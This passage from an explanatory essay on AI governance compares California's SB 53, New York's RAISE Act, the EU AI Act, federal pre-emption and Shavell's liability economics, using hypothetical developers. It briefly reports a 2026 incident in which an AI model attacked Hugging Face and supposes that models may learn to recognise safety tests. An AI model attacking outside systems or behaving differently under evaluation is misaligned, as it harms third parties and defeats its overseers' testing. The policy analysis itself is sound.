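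| Legal effect of a clean audit | What it would mean if a patient sued Tarn, the invented maker of a medical assistant |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Tarn shows the audit to the jury, which decides how much it proves about reasonable care |
| Presumption | The jury must assume that Tarn took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise |
| Complete defence | Tarn wins, even if the auditor missed an obvious fault |

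Tarn could already use a good audit as evidence without any new law, so "help mitigate" means at least that, but much less than a complete defence. An audit also does little against a claim of strict product liability, which doesn't depend on how careful Tarn was. It might even hurt Tarn, because if the auditor recommends a fix and Tarn doesn't make it, the patient's lawyer will want to use the report as evidence against Tarn.

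On 18 September Newsom also signed an executive order that moves some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It calls for studying whether to place approved auditors inside frontier companies and develop a government-verified "kill switch". Both would be more intrusive than anything in SB 53, but the call for study doesn't bind any developer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws, because it lets a regulator take a model off the market. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have four more duties:

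- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its equipment secure.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the European Commission can designate other models. The Act requires developers of these models to reduce systemic risks whether or not they promised to. A developer whose safety framework committed it to nothing would comply with most of SB 53 but not with this requirement.

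The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and has to show by other means that it is meeting them. Signing is an unusual voluntary commitment because the company makes it to a regulator that can already fine it.

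A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework, much as it would in California. It also promises to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before putting it on the market. The company still sets its own test of what is acceptable, but it writes that test knowing it will have to defend it to officials who can ask for the evidence.

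Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the duties themselves. If a company offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

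The Commission has held these powers for only four months, and it must investigate and hear the company before it can impose a fine. It issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, two years after opening proceedings against X in December 2023. That fine was €120 million. A quick fine for a model developer would therefore be surprising. The Commission will first request documents and hold private talks, and these may change a launch without the public hearing about it. Models already on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

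The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That gap is where American events in 2026 were most alarming, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. Signatories to the code commit to managing risk throughout development, but the regulator's clearest powers begin at launch. SB 53 at least requires companies to report on the risks of models they use internally.

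### Which decisions the laws reach

| Law | What it requires | Can it stop a release? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report some incidents; tell the truth about risks | Only if the company's own framework rules the release out, and then by a penalty afterwards | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Same as SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
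| Illinois' SB 315 | A similar framework, with annual audits | An audit can expose a breach after the event | Audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register and be independent | No; developers needn't hire one | Registration from 2029, though the governor has moved some deadlines forward |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Yes; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

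None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or launching a model. Even the Commission has to find a problem before it can order a recall, and a recall can't retrieve published weights. The EU does ban some AI products outright, including systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause them significant harm. That ban depends on what the product does, regardless of how capable the underlying model is, so it could matter more to Wren than anything in SB 53.

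A penalty changes a decision only if it is large enough. In the earlier release game, Alder gained 2 points by launching early while Birch waited, and 3 by launching early when Birch did too. If each point is worth $100 million, a penalty must exceed $300 million to make waiting Alder's better choice whatever Birch does. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general could count 20 separate violations, the total would be at most $20 million, less than a tenth of what is needed.

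Suppose Alder's worldwide turnover is $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine is then $1.2 billion, four times the $300 million needed. But if Alder thinks it has only a one in four chance of paying the full fine, its expected fine is $300 million, and it is indifferent between launching and not launching. If the chance is one in ten, it will launch. A regulator with large fines and few inspectors can therefore have less effect than its maximum penalty suggests.

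American companies may follow SB 53 for reasons other than the fine. A finding that a company broke the law looks worse than a broken promise, and business customers and insurers would ask about it. In-house lawyers also treat a statute differently from a policy. Under SB 53, an engineer who objects that a launch would breach the framework is warning of a legal violation, and the general counsel has to listen. These effects are hard to measure, but they probably matter more than the fine.

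### The case against

Regulation moves slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by July the most important AI incident of the year had fallen outside its reporting rules. Illinois' audits won't start until 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislatures may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. It defends SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later laws will need. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year.

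A slow rule has the advantage that a company can't rewrite it within weeks, as Anthropic has done with parts of its own policy. But legislatures can also weaken laws. Colorado's passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

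A second objection is that the regulator depends on the companies. Under SB 53, developers design the tests, run them and summarise the results, while the agency that reads the summaries works mostly on fires and earthquakes. Ziosi accepts that the companies hold much of the expertise, and argues that government should therefore build its own capacity to check their claims. People who can do this are scarce. Of those who worked on the report, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and another contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. The last move helps the state, but anyone checking a developer's claims may hope to work for that developer later.

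Like the threat of lawsuits, the publish-and-follow model gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to address all ten subjects, but they can still be vague about each one. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a careful lawyer at any developer would advise replacing "we will" with "we may".

Technology companies mainly object to having many different laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a December debate that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. He has a point about privacy and age checks, where some states require a company to verify users while restricting the data it can keep. The argument is weak against SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with revenue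 above $500 million, which can afford to send a similar document to three states.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

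Federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have not yet produced a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state laws would give way to federal rules. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. An order or a policy statement can make states more cautious, but SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

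Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their earlier draft and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cover. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah with a safety bill of his own, objects to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

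Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill is changing. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Governors of both parties are also asking Congress to leave states room to regulate. They propose that the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, the federal government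 would be mostly responsible for catastrophic risk, the only kind SB 53 covers.

A federal floor would still leave a dispute about which law is stronger. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, but a federal law might require slower reports on many more kinds of incident. The bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. For the next few months at least, a large American developer has to follow the framework it wrote for California, prepare for New York's law in January, and answer to the European Commission for any model it sells in Europe.

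## Choosing between responsibility, liability and regulation for a given decision

A large AI developer now faces pressure from its own promises, regulators and the threat of lawsuits, and these affect some safety decisions much more than others. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when lawsuits control a danger better than safety rules do, and his comparison applies to AI with little change.

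### Shavell's comparison

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four questions: whether the company or the state knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions, which is sensible if it understands the danger better than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator who can't tell which companies are dangerous sets one standard to suit the average company. The safest companies then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. Legislators try to sort AI developers by computing power and revenue, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ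 greatly in how much information they can give about viruses.

A developer usually knows its own model best, but it may know less about the outside world. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows of a factor that makes accidents more harmful than companies think. Under liability, companies then take too little care, because they base their precautions on their own low estimates of harm.

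Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes matters most for catastrophes. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation for people and firms. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent a larger disaster.

Some companies are never sued, because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread thinly over many people. The standard remedy, given in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), is to raise damages in proportion. If a company pays for only half of the harm it causes, courts should double the damages. That works for moderate harms, but doubling damages of $10 billion doesn't help if the company can't pay the original amount.

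Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal fees, litigants' time and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. But courts examine a company's care only after someone has been hurt, while regulators have to check companies even when nothing has gone wrong (Shavell, 2012). This advantage of liability is large for driving, where a regulator would have to check millions of people, but small for AI, which has only a few leading developers.

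Shavell usually favours using both liability and regulation. In a numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the people responsible have $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability works better than regulation, but it works best combined with a rule that everyone must spend at least $70 on precautions. Most of them spend more than that because they fear being sued. If they have only $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, regulation works better and the best minimum rises to about $86. Liability then adds nothing, because nobody fears a lawsuit enough to spend more than the rule requires.

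### Acting before there is a rule

Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation leaves out voluntary responsibility. One advantage of voluntary responsibility over both is that a company can act on a danger no legislator has heard of. OpenAI suspended its long-running model in the summer of 2026 over failures that its own tests had missed, whereas California's definitions of a reportable incident, written the year before, didn't even cover the Hugging Face attack.

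A company can also respond faster than a legislature when the facts change. If models learn to recognise a safety test, a developer can replace it within days, while a test written into statute would remain until the legislature amended the law. However, the developer can also weaken its tests just as quickly.

Voluntary precautions give courts and regulators a standard to work from later. But they are only as strong as the company's concern for other people or for its own reputation, and that concern may count for little against the cost of a delay.

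### What a delay is worth to the company

Linden, a hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of $70 billion, has a model ready to launch. Delaying it for more safety work would cost $200 million but cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $500 million to society on average, so Linden should wait.

Shavell's model assumes that a company weighs the cost of a precaution against what it expects to save in damages. With reputation and a fine added, a delay is worth this much to Linden:

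R + q × Δ × min(H, A) + f × F

R is the value of the delay to Linden's reputation, q is the chance that Linden has to pay damages if the harm happens, and Δ is the reduction in the chance of harm. The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the most that Linden can pay. The chance of a fine that Linden could avoid by waiting is f, and F is the size of that fine.

Concern for its reputation leads Linden to count only $10 million of the $500 million in harm. A 30% chance of paying full damages adds $150 million. The total of $160 million is less than the $200 million cost of waiting, so Linden launches. A 5% chance of a $2.1 billion fine, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, would add $105 million. That would raise the total to $265 million, and Linden would wait.

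If the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, a 5% chance of it adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of not waiting. Even if the fine were certain, waiting would cost Linden $39 million more than not waiting. The law could still change the decision if breaking it damaged Linden's reputation enough to cost it another $40 million in lost customers and staff.

The rest of the table keeps the large fine and changes one thing at a time.

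| Situation | Value of delaying to Linden | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | $10 million | Launch |
| Reputation and liability | $160 million | Launch |
| Reputation, liability and the large fine | $265 million | Delay |
| Chance of paying damages is 10%, not 30% | $165 million | Launch |
| Chance of the fine is 1%, not 5% | $181 million | Launch |
| Linden believes a delay cuts the risk by two points, not five | $175 million | Launch |
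| Linden can pay only $4 billion | $175 million | Launch |
| The harm is $100 billion but a tenth as likely, and Linden can pay $10 billion | $130 million | Launch |
| A rival is about to launch, so a delay costs $300 million | $265 million | Launch |

The fine wouldn't be enough without liability, since the fine and reputation together are worth only $115 million. With both the fine and liability in place, a 2% chance of the fine would still make Linden wait, so a regulator needn't catch many offenders if its fines are this large. But Linden has to believe that the delay cuts the risk by nearly three points. A company that underestimates its model, as OpenAI admitted it had with the one that attacked Hugging Face, will launch in good faith. Higher penalties help only a little if the company thinks its model is safe, whereas an outside test might change its mind.

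The $100 billion disaster is as costly to society on average as the original one, because it is ten times as large and a tenth as likely. But Linden's expected damages fall from $150 million to $15 million, because it can pay for at most a tenth of the harm.

### Whether insurance can help

If Linden can pay only $4 billion, a legislature could require it to insure against the full $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. An insurer that understood the model would charge Linden about $150 million more for launching early, which would restore the full effect of liability and lead Linden to wait.

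If the insurer couldn't tell a careful launch from a careless one, it would charge the same for both. Linden would then save nothing on its premium by waiting, and the insurer would pay for any accident. The delay would be worth $115 million to Linden, less than the $175 million it was worth without insurance. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence from pollution cases that judgment-proof firms take less care, and says that compulsory insurance can help, though the research has complications. Insurers have decades of pollution claims to learn from, but hardly any AI claims.

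*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, where operators in effect insure one another. A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, a remedy that Shavell (2005) studies. This would exclude some careful small companies, while the largest developers would easily meet the requirement and still be unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

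A tax on risky launches would make the company pay for the expected harm in advance, which avoids the problem of it being unable to pay afterwards. Linden could afford $500 million even if it couldn't afford $10 billion. But officials would have to estimate the five percentage points of risk themselves, and nobody can yet do that reliably for an AI model.

### Four decisions

| Decision | Voluntary commitment | Liability | Regulation |
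|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for teenagers who use a chatbot | Can respond quickly to new problems; weak if long conversations make money | Works for deaths and serious injuries; fails if the harm is too small to sue over or the company is bankrupt | Can require age checks and crisis procedures; poor at judging what a chatbot says |
| Releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge | Has led to expensive filters; weak if a rival is careless | Weak, because the harm could exceed any company's assets and be hard to trace | The best suited, but none of the American or EU laws requires permission to release |
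| Pausing internal training | The main influence today; fails if the company misses or hides the problem | Applies only if the model harms somebody outside | Can require monitoring and reports; officials know too little to time a pause |
| Withdrawing a popular model | Weak, because customers may want to keep it | Each new injury brings another claim, but slowly | The European Commission can order it; no order can retrieve published weights |

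Liability suits the teenager's chatbot better than it suits the other three decisions. The victim is known, the conversations are saved, and a large developer can afford the damages, though a small one may not, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Lesser harms are unlikely to reach a court. If a girl's schoolwork suffers because she talks to a chatbot until three in the morning, no lawyer will take the case. Shavell gives an example in which a precaution would prevent a harm for a hundredth of what the harm costs. Nobody sues, because a lawsuit costs more than the harm, so the company has no reason to take the precaution. A regulator can do more here with a simple rule, such as a nightly limit for under-16s.

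How liability and regulation should fit together is harder to settle. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of a mistaken verdict discourages companies from doing useful things. A developer that fears unpredictable verdicts might stop its chatbot from answering any health question from a teenager. They suggest safety standards that reduce damages for companies that meet them, or in some situations remove liability altogether. Shavell notes that the law generally does neither. For chatbots, there is a good reason not to remove liability, because only the company can read the conversations, so it will see a new danger months before an official can write a rule about it. Reduced damages would leave the company some reason to act on that danger.

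Liability works worst for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A pandemic could cost more than any developer is worth, and investigators might never learn which chatbot the attacker had used, if any. Governments also know things about weapons and terrorists that they can't share with companies. These are reasons for a regulator to examine the model before release, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. No American or EU law makes a developer wait for such an examination, so safety depends heavily on voluntary filters like Anthropic's, and on companies delaying release until their filters are ready, even when a careless rival is close behind.

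*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability suits many harms from AI products but finds it weakest for governing development, including internal training. Shavell's work helps explain why. Negligence courts ask whether a company took enough care in an activity, but rarely whether it should have done less of that activity, and he gives research and development as an example that courts would find hard to judge. A court could ask whether OpenAI monitored its agents properly, but it would struggle to rule that OpenAI shouldn't have trained a model at all. California's attorney general is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, but that request came only after an attack.

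A regulator wouldn't know when to stop a training run, because the evidence changes daily and only the company's staff see it. But it could require developers to monitor training and report what they find, as OpenAI has proposed. Staff would then have to write down any evidence for a pause, and an outsider could ask why the company had continued training.

Concern for its reputation can discourage a company from withdrawing a popular model even when it should, as when customers' protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. In Linden's calculation, R would be negative. Liability gives the company a stronger reason to withdraw the model as time passes, because each injury adds a claim and the company can't say that it didn't know. But a lawsuit often follows months after a death, and many users could be hurt in that time. A regulator with the power to order a withdrawal could act sooner, though it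 would need the company's figures on how many users were in distress. An abrupt order could also hurt people who depend on the model, so the company would be better able to plan a gradual withdrawal.

### Does voluntary action displace regulation?

Critics of ethics washing assume that it can prevent stricter rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tested this in experiments that told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, even the activists, less keen on much stricter government rules. But the effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

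Two studies of public opinion are less discouraging. They found that when companies announce a change in their practices, support for a law requiring the change can rise, although the effect depends on people's politics. People may conclude that a rule is practical once a company has shown that it can comply.

It isn't always bad for self-regulation to displace government regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can cost less to run than government rules, but that its benefit may be smaller and depends on companies making a genuine effort. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which uses an economic model, also finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs, but that it causes delays. A delay of a few years could matter much more for AI than for recycling.

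Judging by those experiments, a single developer's safety framework is unlikely to weaken demand for regulation, because people still worry about its rivals' conduct. A joint pledge is more likely to weaken it. The White House Accord covers most of the leading American developers, and Trump presents their self-policing as an alternative to government rules. If members of Congress start citing the accord as a reason to delay the FRONTIER Act, the critics will have a good case.

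So far, voluntary frameworks have mostly made later laws easier to pass. California could require large developers to publish a framework in 2025 because several already did, and the EU's code has a similar provision. The chemical industry's voluntary programme didn't stop Congress from legislating after Bhopal either. But the frameworks may have helped to weaken the laws in California and New York, which left out proposed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Lobbying and the governors' own views probably explain much of this, though a governor could reject a ban more easily by pointing to a milder rule that companies already followed.

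### Does law crowd out conscience?

The opposite worry is that legal penalties weaken people's sense of duty, so that they do only what the law requires. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres began fining parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and then came to see the fine as the price of a service.

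A financial reward can have the same effect. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers added a yearly payment, only about a quarter did.

These people were acting for themselves, while decisions in a large company pass through lawyers and budgets. A study of 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States comes closer to an AI developer's situation. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton found that strict rules led to the most expensive improvements, and that many mills still did more than the rules required, largely because of pressure from neighbours and campaigners. The study can't show whether the managers acted from conscience, because pressure from neighbours is also a commercial reason.

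Nobody seems to have tested the question in an AI company, and the events of 2026 fit either view. Anthropic loosened its policy about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which looks like crowding out, but it cited its rivals, its tests and American politics as reasons. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that the law didn't require them to pause, which suggests the law hadn't reduced their caution to the legal minimum.

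The Haifa experiment is most relevant to small fines. A developer that earns $200 million by launching early could easily treat a $1 million penalty as a fee, and an engineer who objected might hear that the company had budgeted for it. A $2 billion fine is harder to treat that way. A company cannot pay to avoid an order to withdraw a model, so its staff cannot come to see the order as a fee.
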